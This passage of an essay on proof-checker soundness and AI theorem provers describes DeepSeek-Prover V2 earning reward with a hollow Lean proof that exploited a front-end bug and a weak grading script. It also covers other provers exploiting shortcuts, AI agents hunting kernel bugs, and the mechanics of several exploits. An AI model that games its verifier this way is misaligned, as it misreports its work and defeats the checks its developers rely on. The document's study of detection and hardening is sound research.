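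Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the usual checks to see which would have caught this. A normal build of the file would have missed it, and so would replaying the results with lean4checker, because Lean had stored nothing to replay. `#print axioms` would have caught it by accident, by giving an error because no such theorem existed. Comparing the file with a trusted copy of the statement would also have worked, and one tool that does this reported that the theorem in the miniF2F proof was "not found in submission".

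The damage to the headline results was small. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran all 49 proofs behind the record through SafeVerify, a tool that replays proofs through the kernel and compares their statements with reference copies, and every one passed. He lowered the count to 47 only because two of the problems had faulty statements that made them too easy. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, saying that discussion among Lean users suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense", but that was true only of the two proofs in the appendix, which were not among the 49. Of the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released, users found one hollow.

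### What DeepSeek later wrote

DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025. According to posts in Jiang's thread that August, DeepSeek described the bug in the new version as a case of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. It acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and stated that the behaviour did not appear in the large model's outputs. DeepSeek also replaced the released proofs, removing the hollow miniF2F proof, and lowered the paper's count for that category from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18.

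A user called GasStationManager took this as a sign that the large model had written the miniF2F proof, since the table lists problems solved by the large model. But according to the caption in the original paper, the validation results came from the whole training curriculum, and DeepSeek then ran the large model on the remaining problems. Those extra runs added two problems, both in a different category. During the curriculum, another model divided each problem into smaller steps and a 7-billion-parameter prover handled those steps, so either model could have left the gap.

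The miniF2F proof matters more than the Putnam proofs for understanding training, whichever model wrote it. PutnamBench was a test, so a hollow proof there shows what the finished model does. The miniF2F validation problems were part of the training curriculum, and expert iteration added accepted proofs to the next model's training data, so later versions were probably trained to imitate this hollow proof.

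### A bug in Lean, or in the grading?

Rute wrote on the first day that the miniF2F proof was "likely an example of an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean", and at first called it a soundness bug. Patrick Massot, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, objected that the bug was not in the kernel. He mainly blamed a pipeline that "simply doesn't check the Lean kernel accepts the proof". Others agreed that checking the proofs independently was DeepSeek's job. Rute replied that 99% of Lean users never run an external checker, so an invalid proof that Lean's ordinary output doesn't flag is a serious problem for them too. He withdrew the term "soundness bug" and apologised for being sensationalist.

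Zhu sided with Massot at first. He thought the fault lay in the program that passes proofs to Lean and collects the messages, and that the model had probably not found anything in Lean itself. By the next morning he had reproduced the behaviour in a new project without that program, using Lean's own build command, and he took back much of what he had written. He noted that the small model had used cardinal numbers "completely out of the blue", and he now thought it had discovered and exploited a fault in Lean 4.9.0.

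Part of the confusion came from another bug, which Zhu had found by chance while investigating. In Lean 4.19.0, `#print axioms` reported that a certain kind of broken theorem depended on no axioms. Lean still printed an error, so a script that checked for errors would have rejected the theorem. With the bug in the older version, checking for errors missed the invalid proof, but listing its axioms exposed it.

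Both sides were partly right. The kernel worked correctly, so this was a pipeline bug, and it needed both a fault in Lean's front end and a grading script that treated a lack of warnings as success. Xin, Ren and colleagues had already used Lean's verdict as the reward with the previous version of the prover. Huajian Xin confirmed in the thread that the previous version's checking script relied on Lean's warning messages, and said that V2 should work the same way. Such a script rewards anything that stops Lean from reporting problems. If the script had checked that the theorem existed in Lean's records, with the right statement and no forbidden axioms, this hollow proof would have scored 0. Lean's kernel could not help here, however small it is, because the reward did not depend on it.

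### Why the model did not use the trick everywhere

Rute asked why the model did not use `apply?` for everything if it could close any goal. Leni Aniva, who develops an interface for Lean provers, guessed that DeepSeek had not trained the model for long enough for it to rely entirely on the trick. This fits the slow early growth in the equations. If so, it is worrying, because the same model would have cheated more with more training.

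Zhu first guessed that the trick worked only when `apply?` printed enough suggestions to push the warnings past a limit on the number of messages. Poiroux found that the interface returned every message, which ruled out this explanation.

The need for two ingredients probably explains more. `apply?` alone usually earned no reward, because Lean reported the gap. Suppose that one in a thousand attempts that rely on `apply?` also include the detour through another level, and that ordinary attempts at the same problem succeed 2% of the time. Attempts that rely on `apply?` then succeed 0.1% of the time, and training makes them rarer. The combination becomes more common only if the model learns the two ingredients together, or on problems where ordinary attempts almost never work. A detour through cardinal numbers is natural in a problem about the size of a finite set, so the combination may plausibly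 have first appeared by accident in such problems.

For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek kept only challenging problems that the model could already solve, which keeps s well above zero and D below its maximum. This would also have limited the trick, but not completely, because a problem the model had "solved" with a hollow proof would have qualified too.

Comparing V2 with the previous version gives some evidence that training made the trick more common. Xin reported seeing no `apply?` in the earlier model's proofs, although that model used the same version of Lean and a similar script. The loophole was therefore open to both models, but only V2 is known to have used it. However, V2 also differed in its data, size and training stages, and the published proofs are finished outputs, so they can't show how the trick's frequency changed during training.

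It is also unclear whether "exploit" is the right word, if it implies a plan. In the mode that produced the Putnam examples, the small model writes no reasoning before the proof, so there is none to inspect. Rute suggested elsewhere that the step may have looked to the model like legitimate reasoning. The equations are the same either way, because they depend only on how often the trick appears and how much reward it earns.

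### Other provers and other verifiers

Other provers have behaved similarly, though few cases are documented in as much detail. Rute recalled that his team's earlier prover, Graph2Tac, had found an axiom asserting False that the team had neglected to exclude. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, checked the published miniF2F proofs of Kimina-Prover, a rival Lean system, and found that 11 relied on a tactic that trusts compiled code. People have used this tactic to prove False, but these 11 proofs may all be sound, and one of them only counted a small set. These proofs show that a prover will come to use whatever shortcuts the reward permits, so the developer's list of permitted shortcuts is part of the trusted base.

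Provers can earn the same kind of reward from faulty statements. One miniF2F test problem was formalized incorrectly. Kimina-Prover had failed to solve it, but DeepSeek's model proved the theorem by deriving a contradiction from the faulty statement. In a thread, Zhu suggested that the model may have learned to recognise such errors during reinforcement learning.

The problem extends beyond Lean. AlphaVerus, which generates verified Rust programs, bootstraps from examples it has produced and checked itself, so it is exposed to the same feedback as expert iteration. It includes a stage that filters out programs and specifications that pass the verifier without capturing the intended task. Passing the verifier this way is easier in program verification because the prover often writes part of the specification as well as the code, and a specification that requires almost nothing is easy to satisfy.

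By 2026 researchers were auditing published proofs systematically. *ProofGate* checks 635 released proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover by inspecting axioms at the kernel level, looking for banned tactics, searching for counterexamples and scoring how well each formal statement matches the informal one. Later provers also adopted DeepSeek's corrected figure. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which reports 86 solved PutnamBench problems, lists 47 for DeepSeek. New faults keep appearing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, unconnected with any training run, that made a bogus proof look checked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

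### Noticing a trick while it is still rare

GasStationManager's main complaint was that current training rewards a model for breaking the checker, and nobody finds out when the model succeeds. One proposed remedy is to plant canaries, theorems known to be false, among the training problems. Any accepted proof of a canary exposes a fault. With three canaries in each of DeepSeek's batches of 256 problems, the model would make 96 attempts to prove canaries per step. If it used a working trick on 1% of those attempts, the chance of an alarm would be about 62% at every step, so a developer would almost certainly know within a few steps. If it used the trick on one attempt in a million, the chance per step would be about 0.01%. Canaries would therefore miss the first hollow proof but could reveal a trick before the model came to rely on it.

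Planting false statements as canaries has drawbacks. Rute doubted that a model would seriously attempt a blatantly false statement, so the canaries would have to look plausible. GasStationManager worried that if developers threw away every model caught cheating on a canary, they would select models that cheat only on other problems. DeepSeek trained only on solvable problems, which would also have removed canaries from the pool.

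The other proposal was to have a second language model read each accepted proof. GasStationManager tried this by giving the hollow miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without access to Lean. Both identified the `apply?` line as a gap, but they also rejected another DeepSeek proof, which was valid, because they could not follow its final chain of commands. If the second model only flagged proofs for people to check, such false alarms would take some human time. Making its verdict part of the reward could do harm, because each valid proof it rejects lowers s and so increases the advantage of any trick it fails to notice.

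## How often have human users run into soundness bugs?

The argument for a small trusted base assumes that honest users seldom write the inputs that trigger a checker's bugs. Lawrence Paulson has said for years that such bugs do no harm in practice. In a 2012 exchange on the Isabelle mailing list with Schmalz and others, he wrote that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs". In another message, which Carneiro (2016) replied to in *Talk on Formal Verification*, Paulson said that as far as he knew nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. In his review *Broken proofs* (January 2026), he still knew of no soundness bug with practical consequences.

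All three statements are about damage. Much more often, a bug sits unnoticed in a kernel for years, or a user runs into one and loses only an afternoon.

### Rocq's public list

Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a file named *critical-bugs.md* in which its developers record critical bugs found since version 8.0. The edition for version 8.20 lists 49 fixed bugs and 6 unfixed ones. Most entries give the affected releases, who found the bug, and the developers' estimate of the risk that someone triggers it by chance.

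Sozeau (2021), in *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, wrote that people report accepted proofs of False at least once a year. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, quote a similar average of one critical bug a year. The list gives a higher rate of about two and a half a year, based on 49 fixed bugs between version 8.0 in 2004 and version 8.20 in 2024. That figure slightly overstates the rate of kernel bugs, because some entries concern library axioms that contradict each other, or commands that fail to report that a user has switched off a safety check.

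Sozeau blames programming errors and unforeseen interactions between subsystems, and considers the underlying logic well tested. The largest group on the list, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs, is in the code that decides whether two expressions agree once computed. Rocq has several such evaluators, and the faster ones are complicated. These six entries give an idea of the range:

| Fault | Affected releases | Found by | Developers' risk rating |
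| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The check that recursive functions terminate has an indexing error | Probably 5 to 8.1 | Barras | "unprobable by chance" |
| A fast evaluator confuses the cases of a type that has more than 256 of them | 8.1 to 8.4 | Dénès, Pédrot | None given |
| Compiled files omit some logical constraints | 8.2 to 8.4 | Tassi, with a second checker | "could be exploited by mistake" |
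| Another evaluator treats the names `α` and `__U03b1_` as the same, so that True can equal False | 8.5 to 8.5pl1 | Letouzey, Dénès | None given |
| The same evaluator compares the wrong parts of two function types | 8.5 to 8.16.0 | Melquiond | "systematic" |
| Multiplication of large numbers is wrong on 32-bit computers | 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 | Soegtrop, Melquiond | "critical" |

The first fault matters because a function that calls itself forever can be declared to return anything, including a proof of False. Monniaux and Boulmé demonstrate this in four lines by switching off the termination check. They also mention that the bug affecting types with more than 256 cases was so ludicrous that it ended up on a satirical website. A person would rarely write such a type by hand, but a program that generates Rocq files easily could.

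Experts found most of these bugs. Gaëtan Gilbert, one of Rocq's developers, has full or shared credit for 13 of the 55 entries. Enrico Tassi found the missing constraints by running the separate checker, then called coqchk, on the Mathematical Components library. In five other entries, a developer traced an ordinary bug report or an unexpected failure to a critical bug. So users run into the effects of soundness bugs in everyday work, but they see a puzzling error, and it takes a specialist to turn that into a proof of False.

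The risk ratings suggest that users could trigger some of these bugs by accident. Of the 49 fixed bugs, the developers considered 18 at least a moderate risk, or possible to trigger by mistake, though often only for people who use a particular feature such as floating-point numbers. Another 14 have ratings such as "low" or "unlikely", and 14 have no rating. The other three need special annotations, an unusual tactic or a doctored file.

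Even so, none of the entries mentions a published theorem that was invalidated. The closest case is a library of sets whose axioms, combined with the termination check, had been inconsistent since version 6.1. Nobody knew about the inconsistency until shortly before the developers tightened the check in 2014.

How long a bug lasts depends on how many people use the code around it. The multiplication bug lasted three minor releases. The bug in comparing function types, which the developers rated "systematic", lasted from version 8.5 to 8.16.0, presumably because few people used the optional evaluator that contained it on proofs where the bug mattered. The record of bugs human users have run into is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would run into them if it habitually used a feature people neglect.

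New bugs still turn up. Rocq's release notes for version 9.1 list another fix to the termination check. One bug that remains unfixed lets a module prove False with a safety check off and hide the disabled check from Print Assumptions, Rocq's counterpart of `#print axioms`. A 2026 VulnCheck security advisory, *coq and rocq prover print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*, describes the same bug and reports that coqchk rejects the resulting file.

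Monniaux and Boulmé give the best explanation of why soundness bugs have done so little damage. They study CompCert, a C compiler with a Rocq proof that its output matches the source program. For a Rocq bug to corrupt CompCert, the compiler's designers would have to trigger the bug by mistake, in code that looks harmless enough to pass inspection, and the resulting compiler error would have to be rare enough to escape testing. They write that this combination "seems highly unlikely", and they assume that the designers wouldn't attempt it on purpose.

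This argument is convincing for CompCert, but each part depends on the circumstances. A developer who samples a million proofs inspects almost none of them, and nobody can test an abstract theorem by running it. If the author is an optimizer, we must also drop the assumption about motives.

### Lean's arithmetic

According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 3 had at least two outside checkers, trepplein and tc, so this record is stronger evidence of soundness than it would be if only Lean's own kernel had checked its proofs.

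Lean 4 has had several soundness bugs. Its kernel has to compute with numbers, and using the logical definition, which builds each number by repeatedly adding one, would be far too slow. It therefore hands arithmetic to fast C code, which must agree with the definition in every case. In January 2021, when Lean 4 was new, users on the Lean chat server discussed a case where the two disagreed. By definition, the remainder of 1 divided by 0 is 1, and Lean's library includes this as a theorem, but the C code returned 0. A user could therefore prove 1 = 0 in one line by combining the theorem with the computation, and Lean reported that the proof used no axioms. Carneiro found the same mistake in two related routines. Markus Himmel tried the option that makes Lean trust less, but it made no difference.

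Another arithmetic bug was found in Lean 4 in 2022, also within the period for which Paulson knows of no practical harm.

*soundness bug* (Carneiro, 2023), posted two years after the first, describes a bug that looks like something only an expert would think of. Lean's `reduceBool` function lets the kernel run compiled code and accept the answer. Carneiro defined a value that was true or false depending on a random byte, then proved by one computation that it was false and by another that it was true. Both computations have to come out as needed, which happens one time in four, so he advised readers to rerun the file a few times. Again, Lean listed no axioms. His remedy was to make `reduceBool` an axiom, so that it would at least appear in the list.

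Carneiro's later work on proving Lean 4's type checker correct exposed another soundness bug, which the developers fixed. Here too, the person who found the bug was examining the kernel itself.

### HOL Light, HOL Zero, Isabelle and Mizar

LCF-style systems have small kernels, and most of their known soundness problems come from the programming language around the kernel. HOL Light runs inside OCaml, and its theorems are safe only as long as OCaml's type system protects them. OCaml has ways to bypass that protection, including an operation that relabels any piece of data as any type. Carneiro (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, says the popular attitude to such exploits is that users should take care not to exploit known bugs. This is reasonable advice for people, who are unlikely to forge a theorem by accident.

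Mark Adams offered a bounty for soundness bugs in HOL Zero, a small checker in the same family. A bounty measures how hard bugs are to find for people looking for them, not how often ordinary users would run into them. In the 2012 thread, he considered the risk of remaining faults in the kernel of an LCF-style system to be small.

Isabelle has also had soundness bugs. Paulson acknowledges this in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Machine Logic about a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that got past Lean's kernel.

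Mizar is a much older system with a large library of formal mathematics. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) describes an outsider's line-by-line rewrite of its checker in another programming language, which exposed four separate proofs of False. Mizar had a small team, a long history, many parts that had to be correct, and source code that the public couldn't read, a combination the paper calls "pretty much a worst case scenario". Mizar's developers fixed the bugs and patched the library. The patch suggests that something in the library depended on the old behaviour, although a patched proof can still establish the same theorem.

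### What the PVS evidence counted

The empirical work that Paulson cites in *Broken proofs* is much older. *A Comparison of PVS and Isabelle/HOL* (Griffioen and Huisman, 1998) was meant as a kind of consumer report for people choosing a proof tool. PVS, from the research institute SRI International, has no small kernel. Its designers wanted speed and automation, so they put powerful decision procedures, which settle whole classes of problems automatically, into the part that users must trust.

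Griffioen and Huisman found PVS full of bugs. Most did not affect soundness, but some had recently led to proofs of true = false, and they thought it reasonable to assume that PVS would continue to contain such bugs. They still defended using it, partly because it let through fewer mistakes than many human colleagues. They added that users had hardly ever unintentionally hit the soundness bugs that had since been fixed, and that they knew of "only a single case".

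The count in that sentence is the recollection of two experienced users of one tool in the 1990s. They did not survey users, go through the bug list or say how many proofs people had checked, and their count covers only soundness bugs that had already been fixed. It supports Paulson's broad impression, but it is a very poor measure of how often people trigger soundness bugs. The one case they knew of does show that the rate was not zero.

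### Why Z3 is different

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and earlier helped write Z3, has said that ordinary users still find wrong answers in Z3. Z3 is a solver, a program that automatically decides whether a logical formula can be true. Programmers often use it to verify software by asking whether any input could make the program misbehave. If Z3 wrongly answers no, they will think a faulty program is correct.

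The comparison favours small kernels. Z3 normally returns its answer without having a small checker confirm each step, so a mistake almost anywhere in its very large codebase can produce a wrong answer. A similar mistake in a Lean tactic would usually just make the proof fail.

Lean and Z3 also differ in their inputs. People type much of their Lean themselves, whereas verification tools send Z3 enormous numbers of formulas that no person reads. Z3's worse record may come partly from its size and partly from the volume and strangeness of its inputs, and de Moura's remark doesn't show how much each contributes. The second explanation should worry anyone who plans to use a language model with a proof assistant. Researchers have also found bugs in solvers by deliberately feeding them random formulas.

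### What the record leaves out

Paulson's test, whether anyone has published a machine proof of a false theorem, misses invalid proofs of true theorems. Most formalized mathematics consists of theorems that were already known. If a kernel bug lets an invalid step through in one of these proofs, the theorem is still true, so nobody has a reason to look again. As Carneiro pointed out in his reply to Paulson, people normally show that a bug is real by proving a contradiction, so the known bugs are mostly the ones that somebody used to prove False.

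Unnoticed cases can still come to light after developers fix a kernel bug, because they normally rebuild the major libraries, and a proof that needed the bug should then fail. A second checker can also catch such a proof if it doesn't share the bug. These checks cover proofs that people still maintain, but not an old file that nobody has compiled for years.

The number of known bugs also depends on who looks for them. Rocq's list would be a quarter shorter without Gilbert's entries, and Mizar's four proofs of False were found because someone decided to rewrite the checker. Rocq's public list therefore doesn't show that it is less reliable than a system without one. Nobody knows how many proofs people have submitted to any of these systems, so even an accurate count of accidents would not give a rate per proof.

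Finally, people avoid bugs once they have noticed them. After several years with PVS, Griffioen and Huisman sometimes felt that they spent more time working around small bugs than proving serious properties. A user who sees a goal close for no good reason will probably get suspicious, rewrite the step and perhaps report it, so the episode never counts as a false theorem. Training a model on the checker's verdict would instead reinforce that step.

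## What happened when AI systems were set to look for soundness bugs?

For most of the history of proof assistants, finding a soundness bug required an expert to read a kernel closely or write a new one. In 2026 several people gave much of this work to language models. The models were directed to look for bugs, so the results show how many bugs a kernel still contains after years of expert scrutiny, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a model would run into those bugs by accident.

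### Ten proofs of False in about three days

The first of these searches grew out of tests of ordinary proving that Stérin ran with Yannick Forster and reported in February in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026). With no human input beyond the prompt, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 Rocq lemmas in a proof about the fourth "busy beaver" number, which concerns how long a very simple computer program can run before it stops. About 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. It also completed an 18-page assignment from a university course on proof assistants.

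In March, Stérin used agents running the same model to attack the checkers themselves. With tips from experts, the agents spent about 72 hours trying to prove False in Rocq and in three Lean checkers: the official kernel and the independent nanoda and lean4lean.

| Checker | Proofs of False |
| --- | --- |
| Rocq | 7 |
| Official Lean kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

Rocq's developers have listed about two and a half critical bugs a year since 2004. If each of the seven proofs relied on a separate bug, the agents found as many in three days as the developers listed, on average, in nearly three years.

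The official Lean kernel is at the top of the table and Rocq is at the bottom, but this may not be a reliable ranking. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If both kernels were equally easy to break and the agents gave them equal attention, the chance that all seven proofs would be in Rocq is 1 in 128.

But the kernels may not have received equal attention from the agents, or equally useful tips. A tip from an expert who knows where a kernel is weak can make a search far more likely to find a given bug, even though the kernel has no more bugs. Anyone can also see from Rocq's public list of critical bugs which parts have failed before. A kernel whose past bugs are well documented could therefore do worse in this experiment than a buggier one that nobody has written about.

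Finding no bugs is also weaker evidence than it looks. A search that finds three bugs on average will still find none about 5% of the time. According to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), a public vulnerability record, every Lean 4 release before 4.32.2 contained a bug that came to light in July. If that is right, Stérin's agents missed a way to prove False in the official kernel during their three-day search.

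### Leftover variables

Lean's developers released fixes for two kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Its fix came out on 22 July.

The bug was in how Lean's kernel handled temporary variables. When the kernel checks the body of a function that sends x to x + 1, it replaces x with a temporary variable. That variable has no meaning outside the function, so no finished declaration should contain one. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems, but not for opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later proofs. A malicious metaprogram could use this gap to make the kernel accept a proof of False.

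The attack works only if the metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already has more direct ways to get a bad proof into Lean's records, so Lean's developers concluded that the bug didn't open a new line of attack. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

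The second bug got far more attention. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that contained no `sorry`. Kumar co-authored Candle, a proof checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers. They had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

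Leonardo de Moura then wrote a postmortem, which skybrian excerpted at length on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Understanding de Moura's explanation requires some background on how Lean defines types.

Most types in Lean are inductive, meaning a user defines them by listing the ways to build their values. A natural number is either zero or the successor of another number. A tree could be a label and a list of smaller trees. Because the tree type appears inside another type, "list of trees", Lean calls it a nested inductive type. To handle it, the kernel makes a private copy of the list type specialised to trees, and treats the tree type and the copy as two types defined together.

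Types can also take parameters. "List of trees" is the list type with "tree" as its parameter, and every non-empty list of trees contains a tree. Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of their data uses. For example, a type for measurements could take a unit, such as metres, as a parameter but store only a number.

The kernel checked the private copy but not the original expression it replaced. For an ordinary parameter this was enough, because whatever the user supplied appeared somewhere in the copy's data. A phantom parameter appears nowhere in the data, so the copy omitted it. An attacker could therefore put a meaningless expression in that position, and the kernel would never check it. De Moura writes that an attacker could use this to make the kernel accept a proof of False.

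Ordinary users could not reach the bug, because Lean's front end checks phantom parameters and rejects the bad expression. The attacker had to use a metaprogram to send the type definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls the bug an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

The bug was more serious than Hulin's because the bad definition was still present after export. When comparator had the official kernel recheck the exported proof, the kernel repeated the mistake. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug even against someone using comparator.

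VulnCheck rated the bug's severity 6.8 out of 10, or medium. To exploit it, an attacker has to persuade the victim to run a metaprogram, for example by building the attacker's project or importing a malicious library. The score reflects damage only to the integrity of the results, not to the secrecy or availability of the victim's system. That harm is modest for most software, but a proof checker's only purpose is to give correct results.

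### How it got past a second checker

Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, which did not have the phantom-parameter bug. Nanoda checked the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had a different bug.

The bug in nanoda concerned projections, which take one component out of a structured value, such as the first half of a pair. A projection includes the name of a structure type, and nanoda did not check that the value had that type. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. A week-old copy of nanoda accepted the disproof, but an up-to-date copy would have rejected it.

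The proof depended on a single expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old version of nanoda inspected but wrongly accepted. De Moura still recommends checking with an independent kernel, since an attacker needed two distinct bugs, but he adds that users need current versions of both kernels. lean4lean offered less protection, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and contained the same bug.

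Unlike de Moura, VulnCheck also attributes the projection fault to Lean's own kernel. Lean 4.33.0 added a check on the names in projections, but Lean's developers describe that change as hardening.

### Did Kumar go looking for the bug?

The accounts of how Kumar got his disproof leave much open. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post by two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, includes the claim that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in launching his company, which uses Candle. In this version, Kumar knew the disproof was worthless and used it as a stunt. Lean's developers also credit him with the discovery, though VulnCheck lists Gopinathan as the finder.

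De Moura's account gives the AI model a larger part. The nanoda bug became public just before a proof that used it. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. That caveat would make little sense if Kumar had picked out the bug himself, so the model probably supplied at least that half of the exploit.

Neither account makes clear what Kumar asked the model to do. If he asked it to find a hole in Lean, the case is an audit. If he asked it to settle the Collatz conjecture and the model attacked the checkers instead, the case is much closer to reward hacking, and would be the clearest known example of a model breaking a proof kernel without being told to.

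Chance is a poor explanation in either case. The model could have put many meaningless expressions there, and if it had merely stumbled on one obscure bug, it would have had no reason to choose one that a different program also accepted. Either a person or the model fitted the second exploit to the first, so the case is good evidence of what directed search can do but weak evidence about accidental discovery.

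Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, had another hypothesis about the timing: models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like this one. This fits the difference between March, when Stérin's agents found nothing in the official kernel, and July. But the effect of stronger models is hard to separate from the effect of attention. Once a false disproof of a famous conjecture has been in the news, more people will use models to search the kernel for bugs, and they will find more bugs even if the models are no better.

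### Which bugs survive export

Lean 4.33.0 came out on 10 August with twelve changes to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies them by how much they matter to someone checking an untrusted proof. Two of them fix Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug. Judging by their numbers, the other ten came after the Collatz fix, so Lean's developers made them in less than two weeks.

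Five of the twelve fix definite soundness bugs. Three of these bugs, including Hulin's, do not affect users of comparator. The second of the three was a name clash. When the kernel makes its private copy of a nested type, it gives the copy a name containing `_nested`, and a metaprogram could declare something under such a name first. The kernel now rejects such names from users. The third bug was in Lean's module system.

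The other two bugs survive export. One is the Collatz bug. The other concerns the levels into which Lean sorts its types. Propositions have a special level called Prop. A definition can leave its level open, to be fixed later, and the kernel did not recognise that some level expressions could turn out to mean Prop. It must detect these cases because it applies stricter rules to propositions than to ordinary data.

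Of the remaining seven changes, one fixes a possible soundness issue, and the others add checks or make repairs where there is no known way to prove False.

A bug that survives export can make the same kernel accept a false proof when it rechecks the exported file, even after the attacker's program has stopped. The other bugs work only while that program is running alongside the kernel. A user who exports and rechecks every proof can therefore ignore most of the bugs on the list, but a developer who trains a model on Lean's ordinary output can't, because the model's metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel that checks its proofs.

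### What OpenAI's models found

The next release, Lean 4.34.0, came out on 14 September and fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three need deliberately constructed input and could not come from ordinary source code.

One bug was in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions compute to the same result. Its test never wrongly finds two expressions equal, but it sometimes misses that they are. To save time, the kernel grouped together expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b, and b with c, it treated a and c as equal too, even if a direct test of a against c would have failed. Its answer could therefore depend on which comparisons it had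 already made.

This made the kernel unsound, even though things equal to the same thing ought to equal each other. The kernel also generates code for each inductive type, including the recursor, the general rule for defining functions on that type. A crafted input exploited the kernel's changing answers about equality to produce a recursor whose type disagreed with what it computed. An OpenAI agent built two distinct exploits from this bug. The kernel now remembers only the exact pairs it has compared.

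The next bug concerned the special treatment of propositions. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Suppose one proof contained the number 0 and another proof of the same proposition contained 1. Because the two proofs count as equal, anyone who could extract the numbers could prove that 0 = 1. The kernel had a guard against this, but it first had to check whether it was handling a proposition. When that check was inconclusive, the kernel should have rejected the proof, but it assumed there was no proposition and skipped the guard.

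The last bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for the kernel and other Lean programs. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so enough references would make it wrap around, and the runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of False. The memory requirement makes sense if the counter overflows at about two billion, because that many references, at the usual 8 bytes each, take about 17 GB. The counter now stops at its limit.

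Ordinary proving would not plausibly trigger that bug, because nobody writes a proof that refers to one object two billion times, but a model that studied the code could find it.

The outside checkers varied in how well they coped with Selsam's bugs and the Collatz bug:

| Bug in the official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Unaffected, but an older version accepted Kumar's proof through its own bug | Affected |
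| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Caught both exploits | Not reported |
| Guard on propositions skipped | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| Overflowing reference count | Unaffected, since it doesn't use Lean's runtime | Possibly affected, since it is written in Lean |

Both outside checkers had at least one of these faults, which matters for how far several checkers can stand in for one reliable one.

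Lean's developers also added safeguards in version 4.34.0 that weren't needed to block any known exploit. The kernel now type-checks the recursors it generates, which it previously accepted without checking. It also limits the numbers it computes to 128 MB, so that a short proof can't make it calculate a number many gigabytes long. Lean now requires version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases. GMP is not part of Lean, but a Lean proof that involves large numbers may depend on it.

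Some of these bugs may not have come from a deliberate audit. Lean's developers describe them as the product of adversarial testing with AI. Max, in the LessWrong post, thought it unclear whether OpenAI had looked for all the soundness bugs it reported or had come across some of them when a model cheated. If OpenAI found a bug because a model had exploited it in training, that would be direct evidence that optimization pressure from reinforcement learning can lead a model to exploit kernel bugs, whereas a deliberate audit is evidence only that the bugs exist and that a capable model can find them.

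### A bug that turned up in code review

The security company Trail of Bits found the bug behind its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new set of instructions for reviewing code, not while looking for a proof of False.

The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string. Given a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition correctly returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean can evaluate a function either way, so a user could prove that the same result was both empty and not empty. Lean's 2021 arithmetic bug was the same kind of mismatch.

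The proof relied on a tactic that trusts compiled code, so this was not a kernel bug. `#print axioms` listed an axiom beyond the usual three, so a grading script that allowed only those three would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and repaired the mismatch itself five days after the report.

### Could such a proof fool experts?

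Max and Thomas announced a $256 bet on this question in their post. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on the community's chat server, and it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to find a flaw in it. Either an exploit or a subtle error in the statement would count.

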